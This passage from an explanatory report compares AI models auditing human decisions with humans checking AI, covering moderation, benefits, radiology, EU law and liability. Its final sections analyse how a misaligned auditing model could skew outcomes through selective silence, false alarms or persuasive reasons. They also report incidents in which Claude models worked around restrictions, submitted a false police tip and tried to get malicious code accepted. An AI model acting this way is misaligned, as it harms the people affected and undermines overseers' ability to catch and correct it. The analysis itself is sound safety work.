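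Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks, and reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Over the same months, it also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and required more confidence before removing content. Meta has not published how much of the improvement came from the model's second opinions, so the reduction is weak evidence that the model checked decisions well.

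#### From second opinion to first

In the same quarter, Meta said it was also using language models to take posts out of the moderators' queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. No person checks these decisions. If a model wrongly clears a threat, a moderator will probably see it only if someone reports it or it turns up in a random sample, like those used to re-examine cleared benefit claims.

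This use grew quickly. In December 2025 Meta announced it would need less human review over the next few years. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever a model has outperformed the existing system in all of Meta's tests. People write the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision when someone appeals against the loss of an account. For individual posts, Meta promises that users can still appeal, but not that a person will make the decision.

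On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would cut back on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a Financial Times article, reports that Meta has already handed roughly half of human review requests to language models. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

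The results so far are mixed. Precision on Instagram rose from more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% in mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). On Facebook it barely changed, going from more than 90% to around 91%. Automation can also fail in a way that a large team of moderators is less likely to. Meta acknowledged in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a single software bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

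### Are models better than moderators?

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models against professional reviewers on brand safety, the task of deciding whether material is suitable to appear beside advertisements. The reviewers had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in every category. Smaller versions of the models did about as well as larger ones.

The models in that study are now well over a year old, and language models have done better than people in Meta's own tests since then. In May 2025 the company saw them outperform people in "select policy areas". In March 2026 it reported that a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also claims more broadly, according to The Decoder, that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations.

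These gains are plausible given how fast models have improved. But Meta chose the tests, expects to spend less on moderators, and has not published the posts or labels needed to check the comparison. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the same Financial Times article, reports complaints from some Meta employees that the models block or hide harmless content.

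heise adds that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If appeal reviewers regularly misread a dialect, a model trained on their decisions will tend to misread it too, and its agreement will make the misreading look confirmed.

#### Checking the moderators themselves

There is very little published evidence on models that audit moderators' finished decisions. The Digital Services Act may be part of the reason, because it requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy for automated systems but not for human moderators. Meta reports that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its algorithms and its reviewers against its "expectations for policy enforcement", but it gives no error rate for the reviewers.

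A head-to-head test doesn't show how moderators react when the model contradicts them. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer. Participants judge whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations is toxic, sometimes unaided, sometimes with only an AI's verdict, and sometimes with a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation of a behaviour that matters to the decision. A platform could run the same comparison with its own moderators and a sample of real posts.

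### When an audit can only measure agreement

All these comparisons need a set of correct answers, and in content moderation people have to supply them. It is easier to agree on the correct answer for a banned phrase than for irony. A moderator who misses a banned phrase in the tenth minute of a video has made a mistake, and will probably admit it when a model flags the phrase.

A user on a platform that bans claims that one sex is inferior might post, "Of course women can't drive. My mother has only driven a lorry for thirty years." A moderator sees that the writer is mocking the prejudice and leaves the post up. An auditing model matches the first sentence to the ban and records the moderator's decision as an error.

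Suppose the platform receives 100 posts in this style. In 80 the writer is mocking the prejudice, and in 20 the writer shares it but presents it as a joke. Each moderator reads 75% of the posts correctly, independently of the others, so any two moderators agree on 62.5%. The model treats all 100 as violations. If one moderator reviews them all and leaves up 65, the model flags those 65, and 60 of the flags are false alarms.

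If the platform counts flags against its moderators, they will learn to remove such posts. Say they end up removing 95% of them, whatever the writer meant:

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the model flags, per 100 posts | 65 | 5 |
| How often two moderators agree | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| Correct decisions, if 80 of 100 writers are mocking the prejudice | 75% | 23% |
| Correct decisions, if 20 of 100 writers are mocking the prejudice | 75% | 77% |

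A manager who sees only the first two rows would call the audit a success. The last two rows show that the same improvement in agreement can go with a disaster or a small gain, depending on what the writers of the posts meant, which the manager usually can't find out. Moderators may also become defensive, as tennis umpires seem to have done, and remove a post they believe is harmless because the model will mark them down for leaving it up.

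#### Reclaimed slurs

The example is invented, but current models have the same weakness. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether models recognise reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. It compared the models' labels with the majority vote of human annotators using kappa, an agreement score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all slurs combined, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30.

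Better comprehension alone would not solve the problem, because even systems that identified reclaimed use with reasonable accuracy tended to treat it as hateful or toxic. Such an auditor could recognise that two friends were joking and still record the moderator's decision to leave the post up as an error. Meta says its newer systems understand more slang and cultural nuance. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, welcomes the newer models but warns that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

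#### Who writes the answer key

Replacing the model's verdict with a panel's helps, but panels also interpret content in their own way. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81. The team judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were unsafe, and took this as confirmation that its system mostly finds harmful content. For the other 16.3%, either Bluesky was wrong or it used a different standard, and close agreement between two colleagues can't show which.

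Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar method. People label a sample of the posts that Meta acted on. Some posts get two labellers, with a third to break ties. Suppose 55% of trained labellers would call a post a violation. Two labellers and a tie-breaker would still judge it harmless about 43% of the time, and a moderator who removed it, as most colleagues would have, would then be marked wrong.

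Changes in how reviewers label content can also change the published estimates. Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that were of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples. It has since also started using AI in this measurement. If similar models remove posts and help estimate how much remains, a kind of nudity they don't recognise will be missing from both the removal count and the estimate.

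Consistency still has some value, because two users who post the same joke should get the same decision, and a platform can correct one bad rule more easily than thousands of separate hunches. But an audit should count oversights, such as the missed phrase in the video, separately from disputed interpretations. For a disputed interpretation, several people who know the dialect or the community could judge the post without seeing the moderator's decision or the model's flag. If they split three to two, the platform should record the split rather than a moderator error.

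## Who answers for the decision

When a decision goes wrong, the person it harmed will want to know who made it and why. Three questions help show whether anyone can be held to account: whether an identifiable person can explain the decision, whether that person could have decided otherwise, and whether a record shows what they knew at the time.

When a person checks a model's output, they can often explain only why they didn't object to it. The Dutch benefits officials could not even see why a parent had received a high risk score. A person who decides first has reasons for the decision before the model reviews it. But if they then change the decision because the model flagged it, part of the explanation is in the software.

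To have the power to decide otherwise, a person needs an override button and enough time and information to use it, and must not face serious consequences for doing so. Under Medicare's WISeR programme, a clinician must agree before a company refuses a request, but the company earns money from refusals. In tennis, the umpire had no power to keep a call that Hawk-Eye reversed, so the tournament that adopted the system should answer for a wrong reversal.

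A useful record contains the first decision, the AI's flag, the person's response and the time of each. This is easier to keep when AI checks a human's decision, because there are two separate judgements to store, whereas a person who approves a model's output may leave only a click. The software still has to be designed to record these details. After an infant died in Penda's 2025 study, investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen the model's advice, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

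AI-checks-human therefore has an advantage on all three tests, provided the person can still safely reject a flag.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as marking students' work, choosing job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

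Awareness is a weak safeguard, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when their model gave bad advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could give reviewers every tool the article lists and still sell a system whose mistakes they rarely notice.

The rules on records have a similar gap. Under Article 12, all high-risk systems must log events automatically, but only those used for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, must record who verified a result. For that use, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

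#### The exemption for checking finished decisions

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk. One exemption covers systems that detect patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives the example of software that checks a teacher's grades afterwards for departures from the teacher's usual pattern.

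Suppose a teacher marks 30 essays and the software finds that the last ten received lower marks than similar essays had in the past. The teacher rereads those ten and decides whether to change their marks. This use of the software would probably qualify for the exemption. If the software proposed its own marks, it would be assessing students, which is a high-risk use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. The person must have finished the assessment, and the system may only compare it with earlier decisions. The human review that follows must be meaningful and consider the evidence behind the original decision. To make this possible, the system should explain any discrepancy it flags.

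A separate exemption covers systems that improve the result of finished human work. The draft includes tools that flag errors or contradictions in such work, but not tools that propose a substantially different answer. It also excludes improvements that change a person's rights or economic position. It is unclear how that limit applies when an official corrects a benefit payment because a tool flagged it.

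The table gives the likely classification of several kinds of audit under the draft. Small differences in a system's purpose can change the classification.

| What the system does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Compares completed benefit decisions with past ones for quality reports | Exempt |
| Flags contradictions in a finished report without proposing a new outcome | Exempt |
| Judges a live benefit claim afresh and recommends a different decision | High-risk |
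| Looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk, because it profiles people |
| Checks a radiologist's reading as part of a regulated medical device | High-risk if the device needs outside assessment |

The exempt auditor looks for decisions that differ from past ones, so it will miss a mistake that officials have always made. For example, it wouldn't flag a teacher who has marked one group of students harshly for years, because the marking hasn't changed. An auditor that judges each case blind could find the problem, but it would probably lose the exemption because it proposes a new assessment. The Act would still allow it if its provider met the high-risk requirements.

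#### Profiling and medical devices

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their work performance, health or economic situation. The rule applies whether the person profiled is the official or the claimant. In the European Commission's example, a system loses the exemption because it evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while checking their decisions. A provider therefore has to show that its product audits decisions without rating the people who made them.

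The exemption does not cover medical devices. Article 6 has two routes to high-risk status, and the exemption applies only to the route in Article 6(2), which covers the listed uses. Medical devices come under Article 6(1), which covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A breast-screening safety net sold in the EU as such a device would count as high-risk even though a radiologist decides first.

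The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps medical devices on this route but allows the Commission to limit particular duties where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by August 2027.

#### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The same law postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards by then.

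The Commission issued its draft guidelines in May, after the Act's 2 February deadline. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

For now, providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

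### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions based on explicit consent, required for a contract or authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

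An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

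The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the scoring company would not have to, because it had made no decision.

The ruling matters both when people check AI decisions and when AI checks human ones. A decision that an official makes unaided is not automated. But if a model then flags the claim and the official reverses the decision without looking at the evidence, the reversal is arguably an automated decision. If officials accept close to 100% of flags, that could support the argument, although good flags would also produce a high acceptance rate. To show that its staff really decide, an organisation would need records of the evidence they considered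 and of flags they rejected for good reasons.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act raises the same question about content appeals, because a staff member can supervise a decision without really making it.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people cannot reliably provide it and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer every complaint about its algorithm by pointing to the official who approves the results, even if that official rarely catches a mistake.

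Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price (2023) add, in *Humans in the Loop*, that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. The person may be there to correct errors, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or take responsibility. These roles call for different arrangements. For example, a clerk who listens sympathetically to an applicant may be unable to spot a faulty risk score.

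Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure. This protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Wimbledon's organisers blamed human error after an operator switched off the line-calling system, although they had chosen a system that could be off during play without anyone noticing.

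#### How strong are the replies?

Some human oversight works. In the London breast-screening study, arbitrators overruled nearly three-quarters of the AI's recalls of women without cancer. The arbitrators had the images, relevant training and earlier scans to compare, which many overseers lack. This result supports Green's proposal more than it refutes him, because he wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular system before adopting it, and to submit that evidence to public review.

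Another reply is that removing the person could leave nobody to hear objections. This is a good reason to keep someone with the authority to help, but not to treat that person's approval as proof that the decision was right. Crootof, Kaminski and Price suggest that lawmakers regulate the human and the machine as one system, which would at least mean testing them together.

As for Elish's argument, the nearest person sometimes does deserve blame. Investigators said the Uber driver was streaming a television programme on her phone before the crash. But her carelessness does not excuse the company for giving one person the tedious job of watching a car drive itself. The law can hold both responsible. A directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence.

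Using AI to check human decisions avoids part of Green's objection, because the first decision doesn't depend on a person catching the model's errors. Elish's objection applies more strongly, because the person who decided is the obvious one to blame and a log may now record that the AI flagged their decision. The log won't record whether managers gave them only three minutes for each case or set a threshold that produced dozens of false alarms a day.

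### What jurors make of an ignored flag

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as mock jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, gives the study's main figures in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*.

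| What jurors read | Held radiologist liable for brain bleed | Held radiologist liable for cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed the finding too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A correct AI flag raised the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist by about 23 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second. When the researchers told jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist in the flagged brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

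Jurors probably needed that information, because many may have assumed the AI was nearly always right. But some seem to have overcorrected. The final figure is about the same as when the AI also missed the bleed, even though a flag that is right half the time is a strong reason to look at a brain scan again.

Jurors were also somewhat more lenient towards the radiologist when the AI made the same mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half sided with the patient in that version of the brain-bleed case. The share fell to a third when jurors also learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. A model's failure to flag a problem can therefore help a doctor's defence. This is reasonable if the model assessed the scan independently, but much less so if it had been given the doctor's conclusion and repeated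 it.

#### Reading the scan before the flag

A follow-up study in *Nature Health* in March 2026 varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. According to its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient whose brain bleed the AI had flagged. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient then received a blood-thinning drug. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than when the radiologist read it both before and after.

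This gives radiologists a legal reason to judge first and let the AI check them. But the study changed both the number of readings and the order, so jurors may have rewarded the second reading rather than the order. It is also unknown whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

Both studies asked individuals about short written cases. A real jury would hear from expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many countries decide malpractice claims without juries. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the direction of the effects.

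### How a stored flag changes behaviour

Every flag that jurors read about in these studies had turned out to be right. The same would be true in a real case of this kind, because nobody sues over a false alarm that a radiologist correctly dismissed. In Aberdeen, reviewers dismissed 1,290 of the AI's flags. If a few of the women whose flags were dismissed later prove to have had cancer, each of those flags could look like an obvious warning that someone ignored, unless the court also hears about the other flags.

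A doctor who expects a stored AI flag to increase the blame for a missed cancer has a reason to accept flags defensively. Suppose a screening programme considers finding one extra cancer worth 32 unnecessary recalls. Radiologists should then recall a woman when her chance of cancer is above about 3%. If a stored flag makes a missed cancer twice as bad for the radiologist, recall becomes the safer choice for the radiologist above about 1.5%. Radiologists would then recall women whose risk is between 1.5% and 3% mainly to protect themselves.

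People who accept flags defensively accept more false flags as well as more correct ones, which can leave more errors than before, as the first worked example showed. Accepting slightly more flags could still help where reviewers dismiss too many correct ones, as the Swedish screening panel seems to have done. Fear of a lawsuit is a crude way to encourage this, because it doesn't help reviewers tell correct flags from false ones.

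A hospital might also be tempted to avoid keeping a record, by showing flags on the screen without saving them or by not buying an auditing system at all. Without a record of the flags, an injured patient could not show what the doctor knew, and the hospital could not measure whether the system worked. A doctor who had a good reason for dismissing a flag would have no evidence of it.

#### Protecting the data without hiding it

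Airlines in the United States analyse flight-recorder data after routine flights to find problems such as approaches that were too fast. Federal Aviation Administration regulations bar the agency from using data from approved programmes to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and pilots therefore have less to fear from collecting the data.

Medicine can't copy this fully, because an injured patient has a stronger claim to see what happened in their case. A hospital could keep the flag, the doctor's response and a brief reason in the patient's file, and protect only the pooled data it uses for training. It should also keep a record of the system's error rates at the time, since they can change a juror's view so much. The AI Act will help by requiring providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions.

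### When the audit becomes surveillance

Employers can also use flags as evidence against employees before any lawsuit. Penda's managers used clinicians' rates of unresolved red alerts to coach them, but an employer could use the same figures to decide whom to dismiss.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that helps workers with their tasks and shows potential mistakes only to them would not be classed as high-risk workplace monitoring. A system that reports those mistakes to a manager who uses them to evaluate staff probably would be. Once the high-risk duties apply, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

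Employees can also rely on GDPR Article 22. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A newer EU directive goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through such a platform. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

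#### How people react to monitoring by software

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments comparing monitoring by software with monitoring by people. In two of them, participants had to come up with ideas, and those monitored by an algorithm performed worse than those monitored by a person. In another, 814 participants imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy under algorithmic monitoring and were more inclined to resist it, but less so if its purpose was to help them improve rather than evaluate them.

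These were short experiments with people whose jobs were not at stake. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of evidence, combining 94 samples with about 23,000 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, and found that monitoring increases stress somewhat. Workers had better attitudes to monitoring when employers were open about it and made it less invasive. Most of this monitoring did not give people specific corrections to their decisions, so the results provide little evidence about whether a tool like AI Consult can improve work, though they do suggest that watching people more closely is not enough to improve it.

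Flag counts are also a poor basis for discipline. In the first worked example, the model flags 10.5% of decisions, and 43% of those flags are false alarms. A caseworker who makes 200 decisions a month would receive about 21 flags on average. Among 100 equally good caseworkers with equally difficult cases, the unluckiest would receive about 32, and a manager who ranked them by flags might conclude that this person was incompetent. Before disciplining anyone, the employer should have someone re-examine a random sample of that person's decisions without seeing the flags and compare the results with a similar sample from colleagues who handle the same kind of case.

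## If the model is misaligned: what each arrangement lets it do

The error rates so far describe models whose mistakes serve no purpose. A misaligned model could make mistakes where they advance its own aims, and an average error rate would hardly show them. The comparison then depends on how much damage each arrangement allows before someone notices.

### The limited-powers argument

A model that can only flag decisions can't carry one out, so it can't refuse a benefit claim or prescribe a drug. If it flags nothing, the person's decision stands as it would have without the model. This is the main safety argument for AI-checks-human. In the error formula, a model that never raises a flag has s and f equal to zero, so the final error is h, the person's own error rate. In human-checks-AI, the final error isn't limited to h, because the model produces the errors itself and people have to find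 them.

The argument holds only if the person keeps deciding with full care, the model has no other powers, and the person is free to reject the model's flags.

In the formula, the final error rate depends heavily on how careful the person is. Suppose people relax because they expect the model to catch their mistakes, and h rises from 10% to 14%. Suppose the model also flags only 30% of errors instead of 60%, and the other rates are the same as in the first worked example. The final error rate is then 0.14 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) + 0.86 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 12.3%, compared with 10% if there had been no audit and people had stayed careful.

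The people cause more of that damage than the model does. If they relaxed but the model still flagged 60% of errors, the final error would be 10.2%, slightly worse than with no audit. If they stayed careful and only the model got worse, it would be 8.95%, and the audit would still help. With the weaker model, a rise in h from 10% to about 11.2% would cancel the benefit.

The rise to 14% is an assumption, and the little evidence on it is mixed. Penda's clinicians triggered fewer alerts after some weeks with AI Consult, so h may even fall when people work with a good auditor. German radiologists found fewer cancers among scans that the software had visibly tagged as normal, but chance could explain much of that difference. Explicit reassurance, such as a green tick, is probably riskier than silence because it presents the decision as already checked.

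People can also be less free to reject an AI's flags than they seem. Tennis umpires can't overrule the line-calling system, so a misaligned one could reverse any correct call that a player challenged. Doctors can dismiss an alert, but fear of a lawsuit may lead them to accept it.

### Silence, false alarms and persuasive reasons

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims, and a misaligned model's aims favour the wrong outcome in 50 of them. Caseworkers alone would get five of those 50 wrong. The table shows how many of the 50 would end up wrong on average under each arrangement, using the rates from the first worked example except where the table gives others.

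| Arrangement | What happens in the 50 cases | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Caseworkers decide alone | 5 |
| AI-checks-human | The model works as intended | 3.7 |
| AI-checks-human | The model stays silent | 5 |
| AI-checks-human | The model flags only the 45 right decisions, and caseworkers accept 10% of the flags | 9.5 |
| AI-checks-human | The model gives persuasive reasons for the same flags, and caseworkers accept 65% | 34 |
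| Human-checks-AI | The model decides all 50 wrongly, and people review every decision and correct 30% | 35 |
| Human-checks-AI | The model decides all 50 wrongly, and people re-examine a random 5% of decisions and correct every error they see | 47.5 |

An auditing model that selectively stays silent does little harm here, because it can only let through mistakes that caseworkers make anyway. But its silence is harder to detect than wrong decisions of its own. If the model decides cases, a random 5% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of the 50 wrong decisions, and that error is clearly the model's. If it only audits, the sample might turn up a caseworker's error that it failed to flag, but even a sound auditor in this example misses 40% of errors, so one miss is weak evidence of misalignment.

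A misaligned auditor can bias a whole programme by leaving one kind of error unflagged. Suppose caseworkers wrongly approve 5,000 claims and wrongly refuse another 5,000, and the model flags 60% of the wrong approvals but none of the wrong refusals. If caseworkers accept half of the flags, 3,500 wrong approvals and 5,000 wrong refusals remain. The audit looks like a success to anyone who doesn't count the two kinds of error separately, because the total number of errors has fallen and every flag may be right. A model that decided the claims itself could also add new wrong refusals.

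False alarms do more damage than failures to flag wrong decisions because they can turn right decisions into wrong ones. They also leave a record, so an agency can re-examine a sample of flags to see how many were right. But 45 extra false alarms would be hard to spot among the about 10,500 flags that this model raises on 100,000 claims, because they would lower the share of flags that are right only from 57.1% to 56.9%.

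Persuasive reasons could remove most of the protection. In the false-reliance study described earlier, physicians who were right adopted the model's wrong answer 65% of the time when it cited a source that seemed to support that answer. The table uses this rate, at which a model that can only flag does about as much harm as one that decides while people review everything. Persuasive reasons would sway those reviewers too, so the 35 in the table is probably too low. Still, the advantage of AI-checks-human depends heavily on b, the rate at which people give in to false alarms.

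Except for the 65%, the figures in the table are calculated from assumed rates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described AI agents that mislabelled transcripts or steered a human coworker in simulated deployments. Simulations can show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often a deployed auditor would behave this way.

### How far the persuasion experiments carry over

Researchers have measured persuasion more directly than the other two harms. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In the main comparison, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models moved those ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared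 for weeks and competed for cash prizes. In a separate test, a model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

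A caseworker with a file open can check a claim about someone's income against the payslips. These participants had much less chance to check a claim about immigration policy during a 14-minute chat. Knowing more about the issue gave participants only modest protection. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This is reassuring about political opinions, but it would not protect a claimant whose benefit refusal takes effect the same day.

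These results are a reason to keep flags short and tie each one to a fact the person can check, such as a mismatch between a payslip and the recorded income. A word limit alone isn't enough, since the restricted models were still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

True arguments don't reliably persuade people more than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but an organisation can't count on a misaligned model to follow that instruction. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs,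 so a second reviewer might undo the influence of a misleading flag if they see the case before the decision takes effect.

#### When people are not paying attention

Persuasion has much less effect when people aren't engaged in an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one of the chatbots covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the strong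 effects found in studies have not appeared outside them.

An auditing tool gets some of the attention that the covert chatbot lacked, because it comments on a decision the person has just made. Software such as AI Consult also requires the person to acknowledge the most serious flags. However, a flag is usually a few sentences rather than a long conversation.

People may also resist software less than they resist other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking with an AI and others with a person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Judging first may help, because someone who has already made a decision and written down the reasons has an argument ready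 when the AI flags the decision, but these experiments did not test this.

The physicians in the false-reliance study resemble the people who would receive flags more than voters do, and they mostly resisted wrong advice that came without a supporting source. But none of these experiments tested a misaligned model on experts making real decisions, so the size of the risk to such decisions remains a matter of judgement.

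### What the power to act adds

A model that can only flag human decisions can do harm by failing to flag an error, but otherwise it needs a person to act on its flags. A model with web access may be able to do harm without a person's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, worked around restrictions on data and tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

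On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

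Because the model could submit forms, it put the invented tip into a police system, where the tip stayed for nearly 12 weeks before the police knew about it. If the model had only been able to suggest actions to a tester, the tip would have been a bad suggestion on that tester's screen.

These cases are better evidence about what a model can do than about hidden aims. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish its task, which doesn't require a secret plan. The report describes selected cases, so it can't show how often such actions happen.

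The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise under unusual conditions, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions an incident that summer, apparently the same one, in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A model that can contact people can therefore try to influence whoever is supposed to stop it.

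An auditing model should have no web access, no passwords and no way to change records, and software outside the model should enforce those limits. An instruction that lists forbidden actions will always leave something out, as the Philadelphia case shows. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations when it could not yet rely on its monitoring.

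### Safeguards for an auditing model

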